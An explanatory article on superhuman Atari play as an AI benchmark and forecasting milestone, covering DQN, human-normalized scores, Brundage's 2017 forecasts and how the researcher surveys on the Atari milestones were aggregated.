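# Superhuman Atari play as a milestone in forecasting AI progress

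## What do superhuman Atari play and a forecasting milestone mean?

Superhuman Atari play is the ability of a computer program to outscore a human standard at video games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. Artificial intelligence researchers took up these games in the early 2010s to test whether one learning method could handle many different tasks. Scores rose quickly from 2013 on, and many people took this as a sign of how fast the whole field was moving. Surveys of AI researchers then included forecasting questions about the games. One asked when AI would beat professional game testers on all Atari games (the all-games milestone). Another asked when AI would beat human novices on half of the games after only twenty minutes of play (the twenty-minute milestone). The two milestones differ in the opponent, the number of games and the amount of practice, and an AI could meet either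 without the other.

### The console and its games

The Atari 2600 is a very small computer, with 128 bytes of working memory and cartridges that typically hold two to four kilobytes of code. Its screen is 160 pixels wide and 210 high. The joystick has three positions on each axis and one button, giving 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 possible actions. Companies released more than 500 games for the console, including shooters, sports games, puzzles and adventures.

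*The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) presented ALE, free software that runs these games on an ordinary computer. A program sends ALE joystick movements and receives the screen, the score and a signal when the game ends. ALE can run up to 6,000 frames a second, compared with the console's 60, so a program can play up to a hundred times faster than a person. Bellemare's team wanted tasks that were varied, interesting to people, and made by someone other than the experimenters. The last condition matters most for a claim of generality, because the designers of games like Space Invaders were not trying to suit a learning algorithm.

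The team started from the 381 games that Wikipedia listed in July 2012. It kept the 123 that had their own Wikipedia page and a single-player mode, were not adult-themed or prototypes, and could run in ALE. It drew 50 of the 123 at random as a test set and tuned its methods on five training games (Asterix, Beam Rider, Freeway, Seaquest and Space Invaders). Machine learning researchers ordinarily make this kind of split because a method usually looks better than it is on the data used to develop it. Ideally, a researcher would run the finished method on the test games once and change nothing afterwards.

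Atari57, the set of 57 games on which researchers usually compare agents, is based on this list but differs from it. In *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (2015), Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues tested DQN, a Google DeepMind agent, on 49 games for which earlier results existed. *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015) reported results on those 49 games and 8 more. Pitfall!, Solaris and Surround are in the 57 but not in the 2012 list. Most of the 57 came from the random draw, which is a fair reason to treat them as typical of single-player Atari games.

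### How an agent learns from screen and score

An agent here is a program that observes the game screen, chooses actions and learns from the resulting score. The general method is reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a numerical reward. In Atari the reward at each step is normally the change in score, which is usually zero, and the agent tries to collect as much reward as it can over the whole game.

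DQN does this by estimating, for each situation s and each action a, a quantity Q(s, a): the total future reward the agent can expect if it takes that action now and plays as well as possible afterwards. Later rewards count for less. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ, which Mnih's team set at 0.99. The correct values satisfy

Q(s, a) = average of [ r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) ]

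where r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next situation, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there. A neural network supplies the estimates, and at first they are worthless. After each step the program can compare its estimate with the reward that actually came plus the discounted estimate for the next situation. Training adjusts the network to shrink the gap. DQN also stores its past experience and trains on random samples of it, because consecutive frames are too alike to learn from efficiently.

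DQN has to try actions before it can learn about them, so it starts by acting entirely at random and reduces the share of random actions to 10% over the first million frames. *From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015) points out that a person who sits down at Breakout already knows how a ball bounces off a wall. DQN has only the pixels, the score and the set of available actions. It makes up for this by practicing each game for about 38 days of game time.

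Mnih's team applied one general learning method, with the same settings, to every game, but trained a separate network for each. The network that learned Breakout, for example, was not the one that played Pong.

### The tester and the scale

The human standard comes from the same 2015 work. For each of the original 49 games, a professional games tester practised for about two hours and then played around 20 episodes of up to five minutes each, and the average score became the baseline. The tester used the same emulator as the agents, at normal speed and without sound, and could not pause, save or reload. Grace (2020), in *Atari early*, found it less clear where the human scores for the other eight games came from, but guessed that they met a similar standard.

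Raw scores do not compare across games, since a good result is a few dozen points in one game and tens of thousands in another. Researchers therefore convert them to a human-normalized score:

100 × (agent − random) / (tester − random)

Random play gets 0% and the tester gets 100%. For Breakout, a table in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) gives 1.7 points for random play, 30.5 for the human and 385.5 for DQN. The calculation is 100 × (385.5 − 1.7) / (30.5 − 1.7), or about 1,333%. The same table allows the sum for other games:

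| Game | Random play | Human | DQN | Human-normalized score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.7 | 30.5 | 385.5 | 1,333% |
| Double Dunk | −18.6 | −16.4 | −6.6 | 545% |
| Alien | 227.8 | 7,127.7 | 1,620.0 | 20% |
| Asteroids | 719.1 | 47,388.7 | 1,364.5 | 1% |

In the basketball game Double Dunk, a negative score means a defeat. The human lost by about 16 points on average and random play by about 19, so only 2.2 points separate 0% (random play) from 100% (the human). DQN also lost, but by less, which put it at more than five times the human level. A very high percentage can reflect brilliant play or a small gap between random and human scores, and averages over many games include both kinds of result.

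Scores relative to humans also depend on the test conditions. *Massively Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) reports results for games that start from positions taken from human play. With these starts, the human score on Breakout is 27.9 and DQN's is 303.9, a normalized score of about 1,149%. Playing time also affects scores. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016) uses the same random and human scores as the table above but describes 30 minutes of simulated play, while the 2015 tester had five minutes. In easy games such as Atlantis, where a trained agent never dies, playing six times as long raises the score roughly sixfold.

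### What "superhuman" claims

In this literature, "superhuman" usually means a human-normalized score above 100%, so the agent scored higher on average than a professional tester with two hours' practice. It may still score below expert players.

Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, collected human world records for 58 games and put them on a scale where the tester's score is 100%. The median record was about 4,400%, and the mean was about 99,300%. They then rescaled the scores so that the world record was 100%. Rainbow, a successor to DQN with a median of about 200% against the tester, had a median of 4.2% against the records. Part of that gap arises because record holders often played for hours, and no one could have matched their scores in 30 minutes. But time cannot be the main explanation, because Rainbow's median was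 still under 3% when Toromanoff's team retrained it under stricter rules and removed the time limit.

Toromanoff and colleagues exaggerate slightly when they label the tester a "beginner" in one of their charts. The 2012 ALE work includes a few scores from someone who had never played an Atari 2600 game. That person averaged 620 points at Asterix and −2 at Boxing, while the tester's scores, used in the table above, are 8,503.3 and 12.1. On a scale where the tester's score is 100%, the beginner would get about 5% at Asterix and less than zero at Boxing. Two games are limited evidence, but they suggest that the tester was much better than a first-time player. On most games, the tester was also far below the record holders.

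Researchers disagree about which standard should count. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) argues for world records as the test of superhuman play. Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020), in *Agent57*, accept that the usual baseline may understate what people can do, but keep it as a mark of reasonable performance. Either choice is defensible for research, but a forecast has to be judged by its wording, and the all-games milestone is worded as a comparison with professional testers.

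### Frequent and rare rewards

In Breakout, the player moves a bat to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks and scores points for each brick hit. Random play scores 1.7 on average, so even an untrained agent hits a brick now and then. The agent learns from each hit which actions earn points, and small improvements in play give it more hits to learn from.

In Montezuma's Revenge, the player scores no points until the hero reaches a key. To get there, he has to go down a ladder, leap to a pole and then to a platform, descend again, get past an enemy and climb another ladder. According to *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017), DQN still scored 0 after 200 million frames. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues write that the first reward in games of this kind can take hundreds of actions, while *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) puts it at thousands. Random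 play will not get there in either case, because with 18 actions available at each of 60 frames, a single second of play allows about 10^75 different sequences. Until the agent reaches the key, every reward is zero, so it has no basis for preferring one action to another.

One remedy is to reward the agent for novelty. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, added a bonus of 0.05 / √(N + 0.01) to the reward, where N estimates how often the agent has already met a similar screen. The bonus is 0.5 for a new screen and 0.005 for one met a hundred times. Within 50 million frames, their agent regularly got through 15 of the first level's 24 rooms, while most earlier agents had scored close to zero. So finding the rewards was a large part of the difficulty, more so than controlling the character.

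Rewards can also come too late. In Skiing, the penalty for a missed gate comes only at the end of the run. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 100 decisions away keeps 37% of its value, and one 1,000 decisions away keeps about 0.004%. DQN makes 15 decisions a second, so 1,000 decisions take little more than a minute of play. In Pitfall! and Tennis, random play loses points more often than it wins them, so an agent may learn that doing nothing is safest, and some agents do not serve in Tennis.

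The all-games milestone depends on an agent's worst game, so a high average score proves little about whether the agent has met it. The twenty-minute milestone is hard because it allows so little practice, but it covers only half of the games, so an agent could meet it while failing at every game like Montezuma's Revenge.

### Milestones, resolution and "feasible"

A forecasting milestone is an event that people can put a date or a probability on now and check later. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a 2016 survey in which 352 machine learning researchers were asked about 32 milestones, from folding laundry to winning the World Series of Poker. Researchers were also asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Nobody could expect to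 check that forecast soon, but the nearer milestones offered some evidence, within a decade or so, of how reliable the forecasters were.

Checking a forecast requires a resolution, a judgement that the event has or has not happened, and preferably a rule for making that judgement that everyone knows beforehand. Otherwise people can agree on every fact about an agent and still disagree about the forecast. The all-games item reads: "Outperform professional game testers on all Atari games using no game-specific knowledge." This wording leaves unclear whether "all" means the 57 games in the benchmark or the 500 or more for the console, and whether the 2015 tester is good enough to represent the profession. It also leaves unclear whether game-specific knowledge includes the signal for each lost life used in DQN's training, as Toromanoff and colleagues hold.

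The twenty-minute item does not define a novice. It also leaves open whether the agent may train on other games first, which would make the task much easier, although a neighbouring item in the survey, about learning a random computer game in ten minutes, expressly allows it.

The survey asked when tasks would become feasible, not when someone would do them. By the definition that Grace quotes, a task is feasible once any of the best-resourced labs could do it in less than a year if it decided to. Respondents were to ignore whether a lab would decide to. A stricter standard, "achieved and made public", counts a task only once someone has done it and shown the result. The feasible date can never be later than the date a task meets this stricter standard. For example, if a lab publishes a success that took it eight months, the task was already feasible when the work began.

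The stricter standard is easier to apply because a publication has a date. But it depends on what labs find worth doing, so a task that nobody bothers with stays unachieved however easy it has become. The "feasible" standard avoids this problem but requires a judgement about work that no one has done. A public success shows that a task is feasible, but the lack of one doesn't show that it isn't.

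## How did Atari scores become a gauge of AI progress, and could they be extrapolated?

Researchers first used Atari scores to compare learning methods. By 2017, people who studied the future of AI were plotting the best scores year by year and reading the slope as a rate of progress. Researchers can compare two methods by running both under the same conditions, but a comparison across several years works only if the games, the playing conditions and the resources behind each score stay roughly the same, and if the single number on the graph fairly summarizes dozens of games.

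### The original aim

Bellemare and colleagues built ALE to evaluate agents that could handle many tasks without being tailored to any of them. They called competence across Atari games a "stepping stone" toward that goal, and thought researchers could achieve this competence fairly soon, but only with new technical breakthroughs. They planned to move on next to the Commodore 64, then to the Nintendo, and so on up to current consoles. On this view, a high Atari score would show that the field was ready for a harder test, but would be little help in judging how far the field still was from human ability.

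Scores started low. The team's learning methods beat very simple strategies, such as repeating one action for the whole game, on 40 of 55 games. The best method at Asterix averaged 987 points, less than an eighth of what DeepMind's tester later scored. No single method did well on every game. One, which tried to identify objects on the screen, did reasonably well on the five games the team had used for tuning but much worse on the rest.

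### From seven games to 49

The first result to attract wide attention came from DeepMind, then a small British start-up. About twenty years earlier, a program called TD-Gammon had taught itself to play backgammon at a superhuman level, but attempts to repeat this in chess, Go and checkers went less well. Researchers also found that the estimates in Q-learning could diverge when a neural network produced them, so most turned to simpler linear methods. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) showed that Q-learning could work with a neural network. An early version of DQN learned seven games from the screen image, outscoring all earlier learning methods on six of them and an expert human player on three.

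The team counted every gain in points during training as +1 and every loss as −1 so that it could use the same settings for all seven games. A learning rate that suits a game with scores in the tens may fail in a game with scores in the thousands. The drawback of this scoring is that the agent can't distinguish large rewards from small ones. Seven games is also a small sample. It did not include Montezuma's Revenge, and three of the games (Beam Rider, Seaquest and Space Invaders) were among the five that Bellemare's team had set aside for tuning.

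In January 2014 Google confirmed that it was buying DeepMind. AFP's report, *Google buys artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* (2014), gave rumored prices of $400 million to $500 million and mentioned that the company's website had one page. Fortune's *For Google a leg up in the artificial intelligence arms race* (2014) added that DeepMind had around 50 employees and no commercial product, and used the Atari paper as an indication of its progress. Neither article shows that Google bought the company because of Atari. But outsiders had little other information about DeepMind, so a laboratory test became part of a business story about an "arms race" between Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Facebook.

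The 2015 paper in *Nature* extended the test to 49 games. In DeepMind's public account, Kumaran and Hassabis reported that DQN outperformed earlier machine learning methods on 43 of them and reached over 75% of the professional tester's level on more than half. DeepMind used 75% as its threshold for "human-level", the term in the paper's title. "More than half" allows for as many as 24 games on which DQN missed even that threshold, so the result was far from beating the tester on all 49.

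Readers at the time drew large conclusions, and DeepMind encouraged them. Kumaran and Hassabis called DQN the first demonstration of a general-purpose learning agent that could be trained from raw pixels to actions on a wide variety of challenging tasks. They imagined a Google app that could plan a backpacking trip through Europe, and hoped that similar methods would help with climate science, medicine and genomics. Bowen Xu's slides for a 2016 University of Toronto course presented Mnih and colleagues' seven-game paper as the first step towards "General Artificial Intelligence". Others were less impressed, including the cognitive scientist Brenden Lake and his colleagues, who objected that DQN needed far more practice than a person.

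The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) still treats DQN's ability to learn joystick actions from raw pixels as a major advance. But DQN had shown only that one method could learn many games of one kind, so the claim that rising Atari scores measured progress toward general intelligence needed separate support.

### The public trackers

In 2017 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, began collecting AI results in one public place. It wanted to know which types of AI it should start to engage with on legal, political and technical safety issues. *Measuring the Progress of AI Research* (Eckersley and Nasser, 2017) gathered measurements from fields such as image recognition, translation and game playing, and graphed them over time. For Atari, Eckersley and Nasser wrote software to read tables of scores copied from research papers. They concluded that learning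 agents by then played most but not all of the games better than humans.

Eckersley and Nasser described games as a ladder that rises from simple arcade games to ones that would require sophisticated language and reasoning, with the agents of the time on the first few rungs. They tracked generality separately from Atari scores, in an entry marked unsolved that asked for a single system able to solve every other solved problem in the collection. They also listed the transfer of skill between arcade games as a problem but had not yet specified proper tests for it. They called human performance "a very arbitrary standard", though a familiar one. The project was active only in 2017, so its graphs stop there.

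Miles Brundage, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had collected Atari scores, and EFF drew on a collection he had made with Jack Clark. In *Review of my 2017 Forecasts*, Brundage (2018) named EFF's project and the AI Index, a separate effort to compile data on AI, as signs that people had begun to take measuring AI progress more seriously. He hoped that others would use both trackers to find out how predictable AI progress was.

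Our World in Data later presented the scores to a general audience in a chart, *Performance of artificial intelligence systems on Atari games*, which plots average performance relative to humans on 57 games. Its listed results run from Rainbow in October 2017 to March 2022, and the other agents it names are R2D2, MuZero and GDI-H3. Showing each agent as a single point makes the chart easy to read but hides how many games an agent plays badly.

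### Mean, median and the worst game

The usual summaries are the mean score across games and the median, or middle, score. The two can rank agents differently. The table below gives invented human-normalized scores for three agents on five games.

| | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game 1 | 2,000% | 300% | 130% |
| Game 2 | 150% | 250% | 120% |
| Game 3 | 120% | 200% | 115% |
| Game 4 | 90% | 50% | 110% |
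| Game 5 | 0% | 0% | 105% |
| **Mean** | 472% | 160% | 116% |
| **Median** | 120% | 200% | 115% |
| **Worst game** | 0% | 0% | 105% |

Agent A has the highest mean, entirely because of its score on Game 1. Agent B has the highest median. Agent C has the lowest mean and median, but it is the only one that beats the human standard on every game.

It was clear from the start that a single game could distort the mean. In the 2012 ALE experiments, one method seemed far better than its rivals on average, but Bellemare and colleagues traced the whole lead to one game, Zaxxon. The method scored 3,365 points there and the best simple strategy scored about 2, so the method's normalized score was well over a thousand times the baseline. The team noted that the median resists such outliers and also proposed a fuller summary, the score distribution, which gives the share of games on which an agent reaches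 any given score.

The median, by contrast, can hide failures. With 57 games, it is the 29th-highest score, and the 28 scores below it could all be zero without changing it. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues looked instead at the 5th percentile, which on 57 games is roughly the third-lowest score. They found that average scores had risen greatly since 2012, but agents published in 2019 still struggled on the same games as those published in 2012. MuZero, a DeepMind agent, had the highest mean and median in their comparison but a 5th percentile of 0.03%. Even the 5th percentile can hide one or two failures, so judging the all-games milestone requires the full list of scores.

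### Brundage extends the line

Brundage disagreed with people who said that progress in general AI was nonexistent or impossible to predict. He considered performance across many games one of the better measures of that progress, though only a partial one, and thought it had improved fairly steadily. In April 2016 he plotted the best mean and median Atari scores to date and extended each series with a linear trend, which adds the same number of points each year, and an exponential trend, which multiplies by the same factor. For example, if a median rose from 100% to 150% in a year, the linear forecast for the next year would be 200% and the exponential forecast 225%.

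In May 2016 Brundage predicted that the best median score would be around 190–250% at the end of the year, a range that covered both lines. In January 2017 he judged that this had been about right, because the scores in two new DeepMind papers fell near the bottom and top of his range. A year later he revised the figures, putting the best 2016 median at about 150% with the same settings for every game and about 250% with settings tuned for each game. On those figures, his first forecast was right only if game-by-game tuning counts, and his new forecasts excluded such tuning.

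The January 2017 forecasts were more precise and came with probabilities. He gave an 80% chance that the best median score would be between 300% and 500% at the end of 2017, and a 60% chance that it would be between 400% and 500%, which would mean exponential growth. The best mean score was 877%, and he gave a 60% chance that it would rise to between 1,500% and 4,000%. He gave a 70% chance of superhuman play at Montezuma's Revenge, which he defined as a score above 120%. He also expected a gain in sample efficiency (how much an agent learns from a given amount of play), with a 70% chance that some agent would match the score of A3C, a 2016 method, using 5% as much data.

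Brundage extrapolated all three of his forecasts of mean and median scores from lines on a graph, but not his forecast for Montezuma's Revenge. For that game, he knew of scores near the human level, and he later said he had relied too much on a few experts who were optimistic about AI.

### How the forecasts turned out

Brundage and Marc Bellemare, the lead author of the ALE work, judged the results at the end of the year. The last column below is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for true and 0 for false.

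| Forecast for the end of 2017 | Probability | Outcome | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best median of 300–500% | 80% | True: Ape-X reached 434% | 0.04 |
| Best median of 400–500% | 60% | True: same result | 0.16 |
| Best mean of 1,500–4,000% | 60% | True: reported means above 1,500% | 0.16 |
| Over 120% at Montezuma's Revenge | 70% | False | 0.49 |
| A3C's score with 5% of its data | 70% | True: Rainbow | 0.09 |

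Two of these verdicts were difficult to reach. In 2016, one training run of an agent from Bellemare's own team scored well over 120% at Montezuma's Revenge, but other runs of the same agent did not match it. Brundage had forgotten to specify whether he meant the best run or the average. He ruled against himself because researchers usually report averages.

The efficiency forecast depended on how much play A3C had needed, and Bellemare could not find the number in the A3C paper. He first assumed 320 million frames, which meant Rainbow had needed 7–8% as much data and narrowly missed the 5% target. After comparing graphs from other papers, he estimated about a billion frames and changed his answer to yes. Brundage had reached the same verdict by reading the Rainbow graph differently. The forecast probably came true, but both experts had to estimate values from graphs to judge it, even though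 it set a clear numerical target.

The average of the squared gaps is the Brier score, on which 0 is perfect and a forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25. Brundage reported 0.22 for all his 2017 forecasts, which also covered speech recognition, Go, StarCraft and other topics. He meant to leave out a subsidiary forecast about transfer learning, because it depended on another that had already failed, but his published sum of twelve terms includes it. With only the eleven forecasts he meant to count, the score is 0.21.

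The five Atari forecasts alone average 0.19 and the other six 0.23. The difference is small, there are very few forecasts, and the Atari ones were not independent, since a single result, Ape-X's 434%, settled two of them. The contrast within the Atari group is more informative. The three forecasts based on trends all came true, while the one based on expert optimism about a single hard game failed. Brundage similarly concluded from the whole list that his forecasts from quantitative trends did better than those from expert opinion or from a sense of which research areas were fashionable.

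A trend would help forecast the median score but not the score on Montezuma's Revenge, plausibly because the median can keep rising as agents improve at games they already play fairly well. A series of near-zero scores on Montezuma's Revenge doesn't help predict when researchers will find a way to make agents explore. A forecaster could therefore predict the median correctly every year and still not know when an agent would meet the all-games milestone.

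Every forecast Brundage got wrong in 2017 overestimated progress. He was wary of reading too much into this because some of his forecasts, including the one on Montezuma's Revenge, had no upper limit and so could not have been wrong by underestimating progress. He also expected the trend to flatten eventually, since each test game lasts a fixed time and offers a limited number of points.

### How much of the rise was computing power?

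Bellemare agreed that Ape-X had the best results, but he doubted that they showed what Brundage wanted to know. Ape-X runs many copies of a game at once, and each copy sends its most useful experience to a central learner. It therefore used far more computing power than most earlier agents, and far more frames of play per game. Comparing its score with theirs, Bellemare wrote, is "more measuring the availability of resources to AI researchers". He thought the median and mean forecasts had all failed if computing power was held equal.

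Rainbow, the best agent Brundage knew of that used resources comparable to those of 2016, had a median score of 223%. The best median in 2016 was about 150%, so it rose by 73 points with similar resources and by 284 points without that limit. About three-quarters of the year's gain therefore appeared only when a lab used far more resources. This estimate is rough because Ape-X also had a new way of sharing experience between machines, and Brundage thought Rainbow might have passed 300% with longer training or a few additions.

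If the two median forecasts and the mean forecast count as false, the average score for Brundage's five Atari forecasts rises from 0.19 to 0.39, much worse than he would have scored by saying 50% every time. He counted them as true because his wording set no limit on computing power, but he warned that readers could overestimate how much progress had occurred.

Both men have a point, but they are answering different questions. Brundage forecast the best score anyone would report, and labs could always spend more to get a better one. Bellemare himself saw some merit in getting these methods to work on large distributed systems, which is a separate engineering problem. But a forecaster who wants to know how fast learning methods are improving can't rely on the best reported scores, since a company can raise them by buying more machines. The efficiency forecast is better evidence of that improvement,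 because Rainbow matched A3C's score with only a small fraction of the play, which extra practice can't explain.

In January 2017, Brundage asked how much AI progress the field was getting for a given input of researchers, data and hardware, and how quickly those inputs were growing. The published record made this hard to answer. In *Accounting for the Neglected Dimensions of AI Progress*, Martínez-Plumed, Avin, Brundage and colleagues (2018) checked what researchers had reported about 20 Atari systems, most of them from EFF's collection. The papers nearly always gave scores, but most gave only partial information about computation, so the team had to estimate many of the figures from the type of method or from later comparisons.

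Martínez-Plumed and colleagues then plotted score against computing time and looked for systems that no other system beat on both. They found three kinds: variants of an agent called Reactor, a fast evolutionary method, and a simple linear learner from the early years of ALE. The linear learner scored low but qualified because it used so little computing time. A graph of the best score by year would have dropped it long before. They also saw that researchers paid little attention at first to how much computing their systems used, and more in later papers.

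Their argument also applies to forecasts. They pointed out that the probability of automating a task can change completely depending on whether the forecaster means at a reasonable cost or at any cost. Brundage's forecasts didn't specify which. The surveys of AI researchers partly did, by defining "feasible" as feasible for one of the best-resourced labs. Such a lab may use as much computing power as it can afford, so Bellemare's objection is no reason to deny that an agent has met the all-games milestone.

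## When did researchers expect the Atari milestones to be met?

In May 2016, Grace and colleagues were asking machine learning researchers to forecast dates for AI milestones. Brundage was extrapolating trends at the time, but not to either Atari milestone, so expert opinion was the main evidence on when an AI would meet them. Four surveys between 2016 and 2023 covered the all-games milestone, and three of them also covered the twenty-minute milestone. The published dates for an even chance of meeting the all-games milestone range from the start of 2023 to late 2033. Much of that spread comes from how analysts combined the answers, and some may come from changes in wording, so it is a poor guide to how much researchers changed their minds.

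### The 2016 questions

Grace and colleagues wrote to the 1,634 authors who published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015, and 352 of them (21%) responded. Each respondent saw only a random selection of the 32 milestones, so just 38 people gave forecasts for the all-games milestone and 33 for the twenty-minute milestone.

The context note on the all-games item mentioned Frostbite, a game that requires planning toward sub-goals and had been difficult for DQN. The twenty-minute item required an AI to beat human novices on 50% of the games with "only 20 minutes of training play time" and, again, no game-specific knowledge. According to its note, DQN already outscored professional testers on 47% of games but had needed hundreds of hours of play. DQN practiced each game for 38 days, about 2,700 times as long as the new AI would be allowed, although the new AI would face weaker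 opponents.

The team combined the answers to each item into a single probability curve, the aggregate forecast. The table shows how long after the survey this curve reaches 50% for the two Atari items and five other items about games.

| Item in the 2016 survey | Answers | Years to an even chance |
|---|---|---|
| Beat the best players on new levels of Angry Birds | 39 | 3.0 |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 37 | 3.6 |
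| Beat the best StarCraft 2 players | 24 | 6.0 |
| **Twenty-minute milestone** | 33 | 6.6 |
| **All-games milestone** | 38 | 8.8 |
| Match a novice at a random computer game within ten minutes | 44 | 12.4 |
| Beat the best Go players after no more practice games than they have had | 42 | 17.6 |

On these figures, researchers expected the twenty-minute milestone around the start of 2023 and the all-games milestone in early 2025. They expected it to take longer for an AI to match a novice at any computer game after ten minutes, even though that item let the AI train on other games first. Different people answered each item, but the gap suggests that researchers saw Atari games as some of the easier ones to learn quickly.

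### From three answers to a curve

Grace's team asked each question in two ways. Half of the respondents estimated how many years it would take for the task to have a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of being feasible. The other half estimated how likely the task was to be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. Someone with a settled view should give answers that fit the same probability curve either way.

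Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, reanalyzed the 2016 answers alongside a survey of their own. For the all-games item, they counted 18 people who were given probabilities and asked for years, and whose median answers were 5 years for a 10% chance, 10 years for 50% and 17.5 years for 90%. They counted 19 people who were given years and asked for probabilities, and whose median answers were 50% within 10 years, 60% within 20 and 90% within 50. Both groups typically gave a 50% chance within 10 years, but by year 20 the typical answer was above 90% in the first group and 60% in the second.

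Grace noticed this when she looked back at the item in 2020. She did not think an inconsistency in one item mattered much, because the two groups were small and made up of different people, but she found it suspicious that fixed probabilities gave earlier dates on question after question. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the same effect in 2023, when respondents gave HLMI an even chance of arriving within 17 years if asked with fixed probabilities and within 34 years if asked with fixed years. Perhaps a list that runs to 50 years makes an event seem distant. Nobody has shown which version produces better forecasts, so the survey teams use both and weight them equally.

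The analysts then fit a gamma distribution to each person's three answers. This is a family of curves that start at zero on the day of the survey and rise toward 100%. The chance that the event has happened within t years is

F(t) = (1 / Γ(k)) × ∫ x^(k−1) e^(−x) dx, taken from x = 0 to x = t/θ

where Γ(k) is a constant that makes the total come to 1. Only two numbers vary from person to person. The scale θ, in years, stretches the curve over a longer or shorter period. The shape k controls how tightly the probability gathers around the middle date. A computer searches for the k and θ that make the squared gaps between the curve and the three answers as small as possible.

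If a respondent gave the median answers from the fixed-probability group (5, 10 and 17.5 years), a curve with a shape of 4.5 and a scale of 2.4 years would match all three almost exactly. The curve would be very different for a respondent who gave the median answers from the fixed-years group (50%, 60% and 90%). A shape of 0.5 and a scale of 45 years gives 50%, 65% and 86%, which is close but not exact, because adjusting only shape and scale cannot match every set of three answers.

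Unlike three separate points, a full curve gives a probability for every date, so a forecaster who missed by a week does not look as wrong as one who missed by a decade. But every gamma curve approaches 100% over time, so it can't represent the belief that the event may never happen, which matters more for HLMI than for Atari.

### One survey, three dates

Published sources give three different figures for the 2016 forecast of the all-games milestone. Grace and colleagues gave 8.8 years. Grace's 2020 post gave ten years, as did *Through a Glass Darkly*, an essay by the writer Scott Alexander on how the surveys had turned out. Zhang and colleagues gave late 2033, more than 17 years after the survey. All of them used the same survey answers, except perhaps for one or two that the analysts cleaned differently.

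| Reported by | How they combined the answers | Even chance |
|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | Average everyone's probability for each year | Early 2025 |
| Grace; Alexander | Take the median of the answers themselves | 2026 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Take the median shape and the median scale | Late 2033 |

An invented example shows how averaging probabilities differs from taking median parameters. Three forecasters have exponential curves (gamma curves with a shape of 1) with medians of 3, 15 and 60 years. A forecaster with median m gives the milestone a 1 − 2^(−t/m) chance of being met within t years.

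| Forecaster | Median | Chance within 12 years |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 years | 94% |
| B | 15 years | 43% |
| C | 60 years | 13% |
| **Average** | | **50%** |

Averaging the probabilities gives a 50% chance at about 12 years. The other method takes the median of each parameter. All three shapes are 1 and the middle scale is B's, so the combined curve is the same as B's and reaches 50% at 15 years. The average reaches 50% earlier because A is almost certain of success by year 12, and A's probability makes up most of the total. C's low probability can't offset this because it can't go below zero. Even if C's median were 600 years instead of 60, the averaged date would move only to about 15.5 years.

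The two methods also differ in how spread out their curves are. In the example, averaging gives a 10% chance after about one year and a 90% chance after 106, while B's curve reaches those levels after about two years and 50 years. The real forecasts show the same pattern. In the reanalysis by Zhang and colleagues, averaging gives the all-games milestone a 25% chance by 2019.6 and a 75% chance by 2038.0, while median parameters give it those chances by 2027.5 and 2042.0. Averaging the researchers' forecasts therefore puts the chance of meeting the milestone by 2026 above 50%, while using median parameters puts it below 25%.

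The three-forecaster example can't explain a gap of more than eight years, however, because all three forecasters have the same shape. In real data both parameters vary, and a person's shape and scale have to be interpreted together. One of the two respondents above has a shape of 4.5 and a scale of 2.4 years, and the other has a shape of 0.5 and a scale of 45 years. Both put an even chance at about ten years. The midpoints of their parameters are a shape of 2.5 and a scale of about 24 years, and that curve doesn't reach 50% until about 52 years. The distortion is extreme with only two people, but a similar one probably produced the 2033 date. The published dates fit a shape of about 3 and a scale of about 6.5 years, whereas a curve of that shape with an even chance at ten years would have a scale of about 3.7 years.

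Zhang and colleagues chose median parameters, citing evidence that they give more accurate forecasts in general and are less sensitive to outliers. They had planned to average probabilities and changed the method afterwards, but they disclosed the change and published both sets of results. For HLMI in 2019, the two methods gave nearly the same date. For the all-games milestone in 2016, however, late 2033 is a poor summary of what respondents thought, while early 2025 and 2026 are both fair ones. In the fixed-probability group, three-quarters of the answers for an even chance were about 14 years or less. In the fixed-years group, at least three-quarters of respondents gave a chance of 50% or more within 20 years, and the median respondent gave 50% within ten.

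### What 38 answers can support

Individual answers varied widely. When asked how many years it would take to reach an even chance of success, researchers gave answers from 2 to 40. When asked for the chance of success by 2026, they gave answers from 10% to 100%.

A sample this small leaves the typical forecast uncertain. If the 18 people are a random draw from a large group, the 5th and 14th smallest answers form roughly a 95% interval for the group's median. For the all-games item, those answers are about 5 and 15 years, so the typical researcher in 2016 might have expected an even chance as early as 2021 or as late as 2031. Adding the 19 people who were asked about fixed years helps only if the two ways of asking measure the same thing.

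The calculation also depends on respondents being similar to the 79% who did not respond. Grace and colleagues compared the two groups and found only small differences in seniority, citations, gender and country of origin, but they could not check whether the groups' opinions differed. Many respondents presumably worked in other areas of machine learning and had no special knowledge of game-playing agents.

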